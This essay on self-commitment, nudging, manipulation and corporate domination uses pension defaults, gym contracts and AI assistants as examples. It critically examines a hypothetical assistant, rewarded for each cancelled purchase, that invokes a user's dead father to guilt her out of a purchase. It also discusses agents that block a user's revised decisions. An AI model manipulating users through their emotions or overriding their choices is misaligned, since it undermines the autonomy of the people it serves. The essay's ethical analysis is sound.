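In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) says he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer seems obvious because the Sirens are fatal, but it is much less obvious when the dispute is over a cigarette, a contract or an inheritance.

One possible test is whether the person is grateful afterwards. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold down Captain Ahab while the ship's blacksmith sears the stump of his leg. Ahab understands what is at stake and begs them not to do it, but later he bears them no grudge. Schelling first thought this case was easy, but then became unsure. If somebody saved his life by hurting another person, he would be grateful, but his gratitude wouldn't prove that the rescuer had done right. By the time Ahab approves, he is no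 longer in pain. Schelling notices a similar bias in himself when he sides with the person who sets the alarm against the one who wants to stay in bed, since he only writes about the question when he is awake.

Elster proposed another test, which Schelling reports in a footnote. Usually only one of the two selves plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, who cares only about the present episode, so the planner may be the authentic self. This fits Ulysses and most smokers, but a person with anorexia may plan with great discipline how to avoid eating, and her friends would be right to side with the self that wants to eat. Reijula and Hertwig also mention misers and concede that a person's long-term preferences are not automatically her true ones. Like Schelling, they still think most people suffer more from too little self-control than from too much. Even if that is true, an assistant needs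 to know which kind of person it is dealing with.

Long-term promises raise a harder problem. In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as only a later self of the husband she made the promise to. When he reaches middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

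Parfit contrasts the Russian with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. When the smoker begs for one, his addiction clouds his judgement, so the friend may refuse. Odysseus's crew may likewise refuse to untie him from the mast. But most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to him, and the Russian is of sound mind. So his wife can consider herself bound only if she thinks that the man who could release her has, in a sense, ceased to exist.

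That defence seems to undermine itself. In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) points out that Parfit also holds that nobody can bind another person by his own promise. So if the middle-aged man is somebody else, the young socialist had no right to give away his land, and if he is the same man, he can release his wife from her promise. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed her too, so she may no longer be the woman who promised, and that a man who loses his ideals still keeps many of his memories and traits. A user who writes a charter at twenty-five that her assistant still enforces at forty-five is in much the same position as the Russian, except that the assistant can keep her exact words and enforce them without any of his wife's doubts.

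A simpler objection doesn't depend on how many selves a person has. Binding one's later self treats her as an opponent, although she may have learned something, like the runner at mile six. If all we know about someone is that she once thought a plan was wise and three years later thought it wasn't, her later opinion is more likely to be right, because she has had three more years to find out. Schelling gives the example of a smoker who arranges an inescapable penalty for every cigarette, then needs a way out because he learns that he is terminally ill or that someone has invented harmless tobacco.

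### Authority from how the user made the rule

Schrage replies that no version of the user is in charge by right. A charter has authority because the user deliberated, committed herself explicitly, was not facing the temptation when she wrote it, and was willing to let later results count against her decision. She must also be able to change it. An agent that enforced her old preferences forever would, in his view, stop her from becoming anyone she hadn't already planned to be.

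This is the self-binding view's best answer, and it handles several of the cases. The crew should obey the orders Ulysses gave before the singing started, when he had Circe's warning in mind. The finance chief's agent may hold her to her threshold at 11pm if she can raise it to 10 percent the next morning. The Russian's wife should release him from his commitment, because he has had years to reconsider and has asked with a clear head. The answer also largely meets the objection about learning, since a user who has learned something can rewrite the rule at any calm moment.

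But people don't always learn things at calm moments. The finance chief may decide at 11pm that the old threshold was a mistake, and be right even though she is tired. Her agent can err by giving in to a lapse or by obstructing a sound decision. Suppose that 70 percent of her late-night overrides are lapses, and that each lapse on a contract like this one loses the company $32,000 it could have saved by negotiating. Letting the renewal through then has an expected loss of 0.7 × $32,000, or $22,400. If the vendor will wait and delaying a sound decision overnight loses only $1,000, holding the renewal has an expected loss of 0.3 × $1,000, or $300, so the agent should hold it. If the offer expires at midnight and replacing the vendor would cost $150,000, the expected loss from holding it is 0.3 × $150,000, or $45,000, so the agent should let it through.

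The arithmetic is easy given the 70 percent figure. But the agent presumably got that figure by counting the overrides she regretted the next morning, so it had already sided with her morning self. Schelling suspects that the search for the authentic self is sometimes a mistake, because both selves may be authentic. If so, the agent has to decide how to treat both selves fairly rather than estimate which one is wrong, and it can't work that out from a record of past regrets.

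Asking the user what has changed helps, but people under temptation are good at finding reasons. A finance chief who wants to go to bed could have another AI program write her a plausible new assumption in seconds, and the agent would then have to judge whether she believed it. An assistant that estimates its user's mood has a similar problem. If she says "I've changed my mind" and it replies that she is too tired to do so, she can't revise her rule until it decides she is calm. That gives it more power over her than she gave it in the charter.

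A fixed delay protects the user from impulses without anyone having to judge whether she is in her right mind. Schelling observes that mandatory delay is the law's main protection against rash decisions. It works because an impulse usually fades before the waiting period ends. The user can set the length herself and exempt emergencies, but she has to define them in advance. A delay doesn't help when waiting itself settles the question, as with an offer that expires at midnight. It also doesn't settle which preference to follow when a person sincerely wants one thing every evening and the opposite every morning.

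Calm conditions don't guarantee a free choice either. Elster's *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (2003) discusses the traditional claim that people bind themselves while calm to prevent decisions they would later make in passion. People can also bind themselves in a fit of enthusiasm, and Schelling warns that the wrong self may act first and use the law to protect its own bad habits. He gives most weight to the objection that others may demand the binding. Once employers, judges or spouses know that a person could restrict herself, they can make it a condition of a job, a lighter sentence or a marriage. Schrage would let an employer check that an employee has a charter and has agreed to it, but not dictate its contents. Even so, an employee who knows her employer will check has a reason to write the charter she thinks the employer wants.

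## The view that steering past a person's reasoning is manipulation

Suppose someone on a diet rearranges her fridge so that the carrots are in front. On the self-binding view, this respects her agency because she made the arrangement herself. Bovens (2008) is more cautious in *The Ethics of Nudge*. The dieter had good reasons for moving the carrots, but she later takes one because it is at the front, and she doesn't believe that position makes food better. In Bovens's view, she has autonomously arranged to act non-autonomously. He sees little to object to when people do this to themselves. But when a cafeteria manager moves the carrots, the customer's reasoning may play no part at any stage.

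On the reasons view, influence is acceptable only if it works through a person's own reasoning. Steering that bypasses that reasoning is therefore unacceptable, even if the person can easily refuse it or the outcome is good.

### Persuading and pushing

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Bryan Welch defend a version of this view in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They compare an employer who offers a voluntary pension plan with one who uses her knowledge of employees' weaknesses to design a plan that will raise their contributions. The voluntary plan helps mainly by giving employees a new option, whereas a default pushes them towards one they already have. Employees can still choose any option, so their freedom is almost unchanged, but they have less autonomy, by which Hausman and Welch mean control over their own evaluations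 and deliberation.

People who hold this view think that steering past a person's reasoning can be worse than open coercion. A driver who puts on her seat belt to avoid a fine has made up her own mind, although the law has narrowed her options. If a government could get people to brush their teeth by flashing a message on television too briefly for anyone to notice, it would remove no options, but viewers would have no chance to consider whether to go along with it.

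A pension default is much milder than that, and Hausman and Welch make some allowances. They accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible if something will shape them whatever anyone does. They also don't object to cooling-off periods or to making people choose, since these counteract poor decision-making without favouring any option. But they maintain that deliberate shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another", even if chance would have influenced the person just as much. They admit that persuasion is rarely pure, since a listener may respond to a soft smile or an air of authority. They distinguish persuasion from pushing by the persuader's aim and attitude.

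According to Bovens, people are acting on something other than their own reasons when they follow a rule that they couldn't endorse if they saw it. For example, people who have just bought a car will readily add an expensive radio, but if the dealer has none in stock and offers them the same radio the next day, they would never pay so much. Once somebody points this out, they typically try to be consistent, some by giving up the radio and others by deciding to buy it the next day after all.

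This test gives a mixed result for pension defaults. "The box was already ticked" is a poor reason for saving 6 percent. But Edna, who already wanted to join her pension plan, can give a much better one, and the default only spared her the form. Bovens therefore worries less about nudges that overcome ignorance, inertia or weak will than about those that lead people to act against their overall preferences. He still sees a risk that people whose surroundings always steer them well will, over time, become worse at looking after themselves, just as a teacher who raises her voice to get silence may have to shout louder every week. He says that only evidence could settle whether this happens, and that it would be hard to collect.

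People can also find reasons unwelcome. In *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, participants thought a nudge that told them what other people do threatened their autonomy less than direct persuasion, though they may have missed how the nudge worked. Even so, an assistant that presented a sound argument against every purchase would be exhausting, and a user could reasonably tell it to stop. Respecting her reasoning includes accepting that she has finished thinking about the matter.

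### Three definitions and two cases

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys the proposals, which include these:

- **Bypassing reason.** Influence is manipulative if it produces behaviour without any input from the person's rational deliberation.
- **Inducing a faulty mental state.** Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice.
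- **Covert influence.** Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that people aren't conscious of how it works on them and "couldn't easily become aware of" it.

Two cases involving Ruth, the employee with the credit card debt, can test all three. In the first, her employer enrols her in the pension plan at 6 percent and writes to tell her so and explain how to change the rate. She never opens the letter. In the second, she is about to put a $1,200 coat on her credit card. Her AI assistant knows from earlier conversations that her father died in the spring and that he used to worry about her debts. It tells her, truthfully, that he would have hated to see this. She feels guilty and closes the page. The company behind the assistant had trained it with a reward for each purchase that a user cancels.

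| Definition | The pension default | The remark about Ruth's father |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Manipulative, because she never thinks about it | Not manipulative, because she thinks about the remark |
| Faulty mental state | Not manipulative unless the employer means to mislead her | Manipulative if it is meant to make her feel too guilty or forget what matters more |
| Covert influence | Not manipulative, because the letter announces it | Unclear: she can see the remark but not why the assistant chose it |

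The bypassing definition seems to get both cases wrong, since it counts an ordinary pension letter as manipulation but not the use of a bereavement. It also classifies the same letter differently depending on the reader. If a colleague of Ruth's reads her own copy, compares some rates and stays at 6 percent, the letter hasn't bypassed her reasoning. Martin Wilkinson, who teaches politics in New Zealand, gives a similar example on the London School of Economics' politics blog. His water bill showed how much an average family used. Some customers might cut back just to conform, but he concluded that he had a leak, then found and fixed it.

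A looser definition that counted any non-rational influence as manipulation would include the remark about Ruth's father. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it would also include showing a graphic film about texting while driving, or dressing up for an interview.

Defining manipulation as covert influence works well for subliminal messages but not for guilt trips and nagging, which usually happen in plain view. A defender could say that the assistant hid from Ruth its reason for bringing up her father, which was that grieving users cancel more purchases. But if it had told her the reason, the remark would have hurt just as much and would no longer count as manipulation under this definition. If an influence instead counts as covert whenever people don't know the psychology behind it, then the pension default is covert too, because few employees know how strongly inertia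 affects them.

Noggle's definition gives the best verdicts on the two cases. It doesn't count an honest default as manipulation. It would count one if the employer had preset a fund with high fees, hoping that employees would take it for advice, because the employer would have been trying to give them a false belief. Whether the remark is manipulative depends on Ruth's history. If she had promised her father to clear the card by Christmas, and still cares about the promise, the remark reminds her of something relevant, and some guilt may be fitting. If he merely disliked spending, the remark distracts her from the price, the interest and whether she needs a coat. The drawback of the definition is that someone has to judge how guilty Ruth ought to feel, and reasonable people will differ.

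Noggle's 1996 account is also hard to apply to software. It says the manipulator tries to induce a state that he himself regards as faulty, but an assistant may have no view about how much guilt is appropriate. The philosopher Michael Klenk's definition avoids this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a manipulator is negligent, using a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. Ruth's assistant fits this description, since it gets the same reward whether she cancels because she can't afford the coat or because she misses her father. A developer could apply this standard by checking what the reward depends on, without settling whether programs have intentions.

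Wilkinson also looks at intentions. An employer who uses automatic enrolment may accept that some employees have good reasons not to save, and may want them to leave the plan. Wilkinson says this employer isn't manipulating anyone, because it isn't trying to control them. A government that plans to regulate if its nudges fail clearly wants a particular result, and if its method is also underhand, he would call that manipulation. An assistant's response to a refusal reveals whether it is trying to control the user. If Ruth replies that she has budgeted for the coat, the assistant can drop the subject or look for another sore point.

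Ruth was probably right to cancel, but the assistant may still have manipulated her. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason, can be manipulation. Manipulation isn't always wrong, all things considered. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away supports a decision she made herself, although it would have been better to find another way. Wilkinson would similarly accept painted lines that make drivers feel they are going faster than they are, if this prevents enough crashes. Sparing Ruth an overpriced coat is a much weaker justification.

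### When an influence is easy to resist

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, defends nudges against the charge that they control people. He concedes that they rely on quick and shallow thinking, but he argues that people keep control if an influence is easy to resist, so that somebody who didn't want to do what it favours could effortlessly avoid doing it. He sets three conditions:

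1. She is able to become aware of the pressure.
2. She is able to stop herself from going along with it.
3. Neither the influence nor her circumstances make it much harder for her to do these things, as haste, stress, fatigue, anxiety or distraction would.

Saghai calls influences that leave people's options open but are hard to resist "behavioural prods". One of his examples is an Indian village where health workers posted children's medical results in public so that fathers would compete. The remark about Ruth's father is also a prod, because she can see it clearly but grief makes it hard to shrug off. Saghai's test covers open emotional pressure, which the covert-influence definition leaves out.

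The argument that people can easily resist a nudge is less successful as a defence of pension defaults. An employee with a firm plan to pay off her debts will probably notice the smaller pay packet and opt out. But a procrastinator can know that she would rather leave the scheme and still never fill in the form. Saghai would judge a policy by how easily an average person could resist it. That standard makes sense for an employer with thousands of staff, but an AI assistant talks to one person and may know that she is less able to resist than average, for example because she hasn't slept.

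Saghai also accepts that his test doesn't apply to people who have no relevant preference beforehand, since they can't want to resist. He says that influences on such people aren't nudges in his sense, although they aren't necessarily wrong. His test then leaves out many cases if, as Sunstein and Thaler conceded, employees have no real preferences across a range of saving rates. Saghai's defence works best for employees who already know what they want, who are also the people a default sways least.

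De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. Somebody who hates fruit will walk past it without knowing or caring why it comes first in the cafeteria. Conversely, Ruth could know exactly what her assistant is doing and still feel too guilty to buy the coat. A designer who has told users about an influence therefore still has to check whether they can resist it.

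Some influences should be hard to resist. Patients can put down a deposit that they lose if they don't lose weight or quit smoking, and Saghai thinks they deliberately choose this burden because it is hard to resist. He also thinks the acceptable amount of control depends on the choice. Decisions that shape a whole life, such as some about reproduction or dying, should be as free as possible from other people's control, and even a nudge may be too much. Many everyday choices don't need this protection. By this standard, an assistant could preset a lunch order, but it should offer only information and reasons to a user deciding whether to have a child.

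### Whether a default gives people a reason

Some philosophers deny that defaults bypass reasoning. They say that people treat a preset option as a recommendation, that following a recommendation is often rational, and that it makes sense to rely on one more when tired, just as someone who knows nothing about engines relies on a mechanic. Following defaults can lead to mistakes, but so can careful deliberation from false premises. On this account, a bad default works like a lie, by misleading a person's reasoning rather than bypassing it.

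This is right about some employees. Experiments on organ donation and retirement saving found that people infer a policymaker's attitude from a default. If Ruth's colleague reads her letter, assumes that the employer chose 6 percent with some care and decides to trust that choice, she has a reason to keep the default, and it is a good one if her assumption is correct.

But it can't explain why the default was so powerful in the Afghan savings experiment, where employees had no reason to treat the default as advice. Even if they were following a habit that usually leads them to good advice, that habit doesn't give an employee a reason to accept the default when she knows that nobody is advising her. And somebody like Ruth, who never opens the letter, gets no advice from the default at all.

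An assistant can make its advice explicit. If it gives Ruth its reasons for suggesting 3 percent, she can check them, and if she disagrees, she knows what she is disagreeing with. If she has read the explanation, it matters less whether the assistant presets 3 percent or waits for her answer.

### Defaults in the dark

Bovens writes that the mechanisms behind nudges "typically work better in the dark". If so, anyone who sets a default has to choose between honesty and effectiveness. Bovens looks for a compromise in the kind of openness people need. Thaler and Sunstein object to subliminal messages even if a government announces that it will use them. Bovens infers that announcing a type of influence isn't enough, and that people must also be able to detect each instance. He asks only that a watchful person could work out what the arrangement is for and complain. He doesn't require a sign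 beside the cafeteria counter explaining why the fruit comes first, because he expects that the sign would weaken the effect.

A pension default passes this test easily, but a message that an assistant has timed for one user may not. A diner can look along the whole counter, but a user who gets a savings suggestion at nine in the evening can't see, however watchful she is, that the program tried other hours and found her most compliant at nine. She would need a record of what it tried and why it chose that hour.

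Bovens supports his factual claim with examples rather than experiments. Later evidence mostly contradicts it, at least for defaults. The Afghan default worked even though employees knew a lottery had set it. In *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) cite several experiments in which nudges worked just as well when people knew about them, though they warn that this may not hold everywhere.

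Their own experiment involved 1,518 British citizens. They first explained what a nudge is, using organ donation and charity newsletters as examples of defaults, and asked participants whether they consented to being nudged. Seventy-one percent agreed and 29 percent refused. Everyone, including those who refused, could then give up to £10 of extra survey winnings to a charity, with £2 marked as the default. Of those who had consented, 68 percent kept the default, compared with 66 percent of those who had refused. The average gifts were £4.50 and £4.10 respectively, too close to count as a real difference.

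Gerver and colleagues then told participants about the nudge and, where it applied, that it had gone against their wishes. Everyone could change their donation, but only 6 percent of those who had consented and 7 percent of those who had refused wanted to. Average donations stayed the same.

Participants therefore knew about this type of influence before they chose, and learned afterwards that it had been used on them. Neither kind of knowledge seems to have made much difference. But the experiment had no group without a default, so it can't show how much the £2 default changed what people gave. And since people learned about the specific default only after choosing a donation, some may have left it unchanged because taking money back from a charity looks mean. The result is better evidence that people rarely undo a default after learning about it than that a default works just as well when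 people are warned beforehand.

A default that still works after people are told about it isn't necessarily legitimate. One employee may keep a 6 percent savings rate because she agrees with it, while another keeps it because she still hasn't got round to the form. Only the first has used her judgement, however clearly the employer explained the default, but an experiment would count both as successes. The disclosure can also influence people, since "we chose this rate to help you save" is a recommendation.

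Telling users about a tactic is more informative when it stops the tactic from working. The encyclopedia quotes Alan Strudler's suggestion that influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it came about. If users stop responding to a tactic once they know about it, a developer has good evidence that it relied on their ignorance. If they keep responding, they may agree with it, or they may be tired, embarrassed or grieving. A developer also has less excuse for keeping a default secret if most of its effect survives disclosure.

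Gerver and colleagues also suggest asking for consent. In their study, participants who were nudged after refusing reported 1.3 points more resentment and about 1.6 points less happiness, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who had agreed. The paper's title attributes the lower welfare to overriding their refusal. The gaps remained when the researchers matched participants on traits such as trust and political ideology, but they nudged everyone who refused, so they couldn't compare these participants with refusers who were left alone. That comparison is needed because people who dislike nudges enough to refuse one would presumably resent it more than people who don't mind, and they might also have been less happy to begin with.

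Consent matters morally regardless of its effect on happiness. Wilkinson thinks manipulation is not wrong at all if its target agrees to it, and says he would have welcomed automatic enrolment in a pension, which he took eight years to join. An employer has to set some default for everybody, including people who would refuse to be nudged, but an assistant could ask each user and respect the answer. It should ask about particular methods, because a user who agrees to preset savings transfers hasn't also agreed to be reminded of her dead father whenever she goes shopping.

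### Assistants that ask questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, wants assistants to arrange people's choices much less. He thinks that people may be unable to cope with the number and difficulty of modern choices without AI, but that if an AI frames their choices for them, they may get "autocomplete for life", in which the priorities that determine where they end up are no longer their own. Like the proponents of SocrAI, he wants assistants to question their users and let them reach their own conclusions.

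Koralus also challenges the claim that nudging is inevitable. Every city has a layout, but many old cities grew without a planner, and it would be odd to call their layouts urban planning. Likewise, every choice is presented in some form, but that doesn't mean somebody must design the form to produce a particular result. He adds that researchers have to work hard to find framing effects that shift choices much, and that some of these effects fade as people gain experience. For many decisions, then, several wordings would lead to about the same choices.

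This seems right about wording but less so about defaults, because something has to happen when nobody answers. Koralus finds it entirely plausible that asking people to make every such choice would drastically overtax their attention. An assistant built on his principles would still have to preset many choices, and would need a way to decide which questions are worth asking.

Asking a question would work well for Ruth's pension. After showing her the figures, her assistant could ask whether she wants to stay, leave or change the rate, and then fill in the form. This removes the effort that keeps procrastinators at the wrong rate, and it relies on her judgement instead of her inertia. Koralus argues for this kind of design but does not test it, so we don't know how often users would think about the question rather than tap the first answer.

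Phrasing a remark as a question does little to guarantee that it isn't manipulative. "Do you still want to clear the card by Christmas?" and "What would your father say?" are both questions, but the second could be as manipulative as the remark it replaces. A better test is whether the question brings up something Ruth considers relevant, and whether the assistant would accept an answer its makers didn't want.

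Reasoning also requires a person to know when to distrust what she hears. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, divide autonomy into competence, which includes the ability to plan and to monitor one's own thinking, and authenticity, which means having values that are really one's own. They argue that AI advice can damage competence because it rarely comes with signs of failure. A radiologist can see that a patient has moved during a scan, and a pilot has warning lights, but bad advice from an AI system often looks like good advice. Users then rely on it too much or too little.

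They therefore want systems that signal when they may be wrong. A confidence score isn't always enough, since AI systems can be wildly wrong with high confidence. A savings assistant might be more useful if it named the information it lacks. If it recommends 3 percent without knowing about a loan that Ruth took out with her sister, it could say that it has assumed she has no other debts, so that she would know what to correct.

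Buijsman and colleagues also want designers to decide carefully which tasks to give the machine. They don't think every lost skill matters. A person who lets software do her arithmetic may be better able to pursue her goals, but losing control over her values is much more serious. In Ruth's case, the assistant can work out what the coat will cost with interest, but it should leave her to decide how much the coat matters to her compared with paying off the card a month sooner.

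To protect users' values, they recommend some friction, meaning small obstacles that make people stop and think. But friction can also push people toward a particular choice. If an assistant imposes a pause before every large purchase but none before a transfer into a locked savings account, it favours saving, even if its designers say the pause is meant to encourage reflection. Hausman and Welch's exemption for cooling-off periods would cover the pause only if the assistant imposed it before both purchases and transfers.

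## The view that control and profit decide the matter

Suppose an assistant pauses before every large purchase and every large transfer into savings, so that it favours neither. The company that runs it could remove the pause before transfers overnight, perhaps because a bank has offered it a commission on new deposits. On the non-domination view, the user's agency is already weaker if only the company's goodwill prevents this. People who hold this view ask who can change how the assistant influences the user, who is accountable for that influence and who profits from it.

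### One prompt with two purposes

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report the conclusions of thirty experts who met for three days to discuss AI agents. In one example, an agent tells someone to stand up. The prompt may well serve her interests if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if the agent gives it mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules about how customers should behave.

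A libertarian paternalist may see little difference, since the user can ignore either prompt and standing up may do her good both times. On the reasons view, the second prompt is wrong if she mistakenly believes it is about her health. Even if she knows about the insurer, the prompts can differ on a day when her back hurts, because an agent that serves her health should leave her alone, while one that serves the insurer still has a target to meet. The insurer might also raise the target from six times a day to twelve without asking her. The arrangement would be much less troubling if she had joined it for a discount and could leave without losing her cover.

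She may also struggle to find out whom to complain to. Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent may combine a model, tools and stored memories from different companies, and that one company may hold the records another needs to explain a decision. Advertisers, platform operators and developers can turn the agent against her without hacking it, through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives.

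### When the power to nudge is domination

Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, uses the term "alien control" for a power to influence someone's life that the person does not control. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to his candy cabinet, on the understanding that she will return it at 24 hours' notice. She interferes with his choices, but on his terms, so she doesn't dominate him. If she could keep the key for as long as she liked, he would be in her power even if she always gave it back.

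The man doesn't have to supervise her constantly to stay in control, just as a rider controls a horse that is going the right way as long as she could turn it if it strayed. But consenting once isn't enough, because a person can consent to a power and then lose all control over it. This may have happened to an assistant's user who tapped "I agree" two years ago.

Schmidt's main argument is that governments can nudge their citizens without dominating them if they meet two conditions. The first is transparency. He adopts Bovens's test, which requires that a watchful person could detect each nudge and work out its purpose. The second is democratic control, which requires elections, courts and regulators that can check officials, and citizens' groups that contest decisions. He thinks nudges can meet both conditions at least as easily as many ordinary policies. A pension default, for example,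 is probably easier to understand than the rules on car safety or prescription drugs.

He then argues that anyone who worries about domination should want more public nudging to contain companies, which nudge people constantly and usually without either safeguard. For example, a government could require stricter privacy defaults, or put traffic-light labels on food whose packaging makes it look healthier than it is.

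Schmidt gives three reasons to doubt that customers control companies by taking their business elsewhere. A company that loses a customer may not know why, and may respond with more aggressive marketing. Customers can't punish a nudge they haven't noticed. And a nudge that sells things increases demand, so the market rewards it.

These are good answers, but Schmidt shows only that public nudging can avoid domination, not that any particular government's nudging does. A vote also gives much less control than the right to get a key back. Schmidt replies that citizens can control policies indirectly, through representatives and pressure groups, but that is little comfort to someone who has been outvoted. A personal assistant could give her control closer to that in the candy cabinet example by listing its prompts, explaining the purpose of each and letting her turn each one off.

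The most contentious part of the view is that a power can dominate people even if nobody uses it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe a case that makes this more plausible. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them, but did not deny that it could. A parent could believe the company and still object that only its own policy prevented it from doing so.

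### Steering that adjusts itself

*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) explains why software increases this kind of power. Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps navigation. Drivers can disregard both, but the hump is the same for everyone and slows even ambulances. If a driver ignores a direction from Google Maps, the program calculates a new one from her position and the traffic. Yeung calls steering that is personal and keeps changing in response to data a "hypernudge". The program learns from what this driver and millions of others do, and the company can keep the data for other purposes.

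Yeung adds that a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, whereas Facebook can influence millions of people at once. At the time, an average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300, and Facebook typically changed the program that ranked the posts two or three times a week. She calls hypernudges extraordinarily powerful, but she bases this on their design and does not measure their effects. But her point about scale doesn't require a strong effect. Hardly anyone would notice a ranking change that altered the decisions of one user in 200, yet among ten million users it would alter the decisions of 50,000 people.

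Companies usually defend such practices by pointing out that users agreed to them. Yeung doubts that this agreement means much. One study estimated that reading every privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year. Companies also collect data for purposes they haven't thought of yet, so they can't describe those purposes in advance. When Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether emotions spread between users, it said they had consented by accepting its terms. Yeung replies that these users could not reasonably have expected the experiment. She also argues that people who let a company process their data haven't thereby agreed to be deceived.

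A hypernudge isn't always sinister. With Google Maps, the driver chooses the destination and will notice if she arrives late. But if the company sold detours past a restaurant that added two minutes to each driver's trip, she would probably blame the traffic. An AI assistant's user is in a similar position when she can't compare the advice she received with what the assistant would have said without a sponsor.

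### Profiting from customers who misjudge themselves

A company can also profit from its customers' mistakes without hiding anything. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Two of the clubs charged $70 to $85 a month for a membership that continued until the member cancelled it. An annual membership cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year. Anyone could instead buy ten visits for $100.

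In their first six months, members who paid the monthly fee without an employer's subsidy spent an average of $75.26 and visited 4.36 times a month. They paid about $17 a visit, when they could have paid $10. Eighty percent would have saved money by buying passes for the same number of visits. Over a whole membership, they lost an average of $614 out of the $1,423 they paid.

They may have chosen the membership because they expected to exercise more than they did. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked 48 gym-goers in a shopping mall how often they would go the following month, and the answers averaged 9.5 visits. Members of the three clubs averaged 4.17 visits a month. At 9.5 visits, a $75 monthly fee works out to about $8 a visit, which is a good price for someone who expects to go that often. The people in the mall weren't members of these clubs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

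Members also misjudged how soon they would leave. Monthly members cancelled an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit, and at about $80 a month they paid roughly $185 for nothing. They were 17 percent more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year, although they paid extra for the right to leave at any time. The likely reason is that monthly memberships continued by default, while annual ones ended unless the member renewed. People who began with an annual contract paid no more on average over their whole membership than they would have paid for passes.

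Some members may have wanted a flat fee as a commitment device, because it made each further visit free. That could explain why they paid more per visit, but not why people expected to go twice as often as members went, or why members were slow to cancel. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings. In either case, members paid the club for visits they never made.

In *Contract Design and Self-control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) predict that a profit-seeking company whose customers underestimate their own present bias will charge fees late in the contract and make switching difficult. Real contracts for credit cards, gambling and mobile phones fit this prediction. Ariobumi's *From Nudge to Hypernudge* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission accused Amazon in 2023 of steering people into Prime subscriptions and making them hard to cancel.

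Competition may not solve the problem, even though a rival could offer a fairer contract. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) shows why with a mathematical model. A customer takes out a loan and repays q in the first period and r in the second. Beforehand, she wants to keep the total burden, k(q) + k(r), low. When the first payment falls due, she gives the later one less weight and tries to minimize k(q) + βk(r).

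A lender can exploit this. In a simplified example that counts burdens in dollars, a customer owes $100 now, or $142 if she pays later. Her β is 0.7, but she believes it is 0.71.

- When she signs, she predicts that the later payment will feel like 0.71 × 142 = $100.82. That is more than $100, so she expects to pay on time.
- When the payment falls due, it feels like 0.7 × 142 = $99.40. She delays and pays $42 extra.

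She misjudged her β by only 0.01, yet the lender can charge her as much as if she had thought it was 0.9. A customer who knew her β exactly would foresee the delay and refuse the contract. Competition doesn't protect customers who misjudge theirs, because lenders compete by using the expected penalties to make the basic terms look cheaper. A lender that charged no penalty would have to advertise a higher price, and customers who expect to pay on time would go elsewhere.

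Heidhues and Kőszegi therefore suggest banning large penalties for delaying small amounts. If the customer could delay any part of the payment at a single interest rate, a slight misjudgement would have only a slight effect. The ban can do less for very naive customers, in which case a cap on interest rates might also be needed. These results come from a model in which everyone eventually repays, so they don't show how much real borrowers lose.

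### Who receives the penalty

Commitment services also collect money when people fail to do what they planned. On stickK, a website the economists Dean Karlan and Ian Ayres co-founded, a user can stake money on a goal and choose whether it goes to a charity, another person or an "anti-charity" (an organization she dislikes) if she fails. Beeminder plots a user's progress against a target line, charges her if she falls behind and keeps the money. The charge rises after repeated failures, up to a limit she can set. She can make the goal easier, but the change takes effect only after a week.

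Beeminder's founders openly defend its charges as the price of a service that keeps people on track most of the time, and they argue that users who don't find it worth the money will leave. stickK relies more on the user's choice of who receives the money, because the thought of paying for a cause she hates may motivate her more than a fee would. A gift to a charity she likes may motivate her less, since she can tell herself the money did some good.

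It matters who receives the penalties. Suppose 100 users have each staked $50, and a reminder on the last evening would reduce breaches from 30 to 20. A company that passes the penalties to charity loses nothing by sending the reminder, but one that keeps them gives up $500. If each user it retains is worth $60 in later income, the company recovers this money only if the reminder persuades at least nine users to stay who would otherwise have left.

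Beeminder's defence therefore depends on dissatisfied users leaving promptly. The gym members didn't, but a Beeminder user is more likely to notice the problem, because each charge follows a missed target, whereas a gym's monthly bill is the same whether she went or not. Even so, she may keep expecting the next month to be different. John's *When Commitment Fails* presents evidence that people frequently choose commitment contracts that don't work for them.

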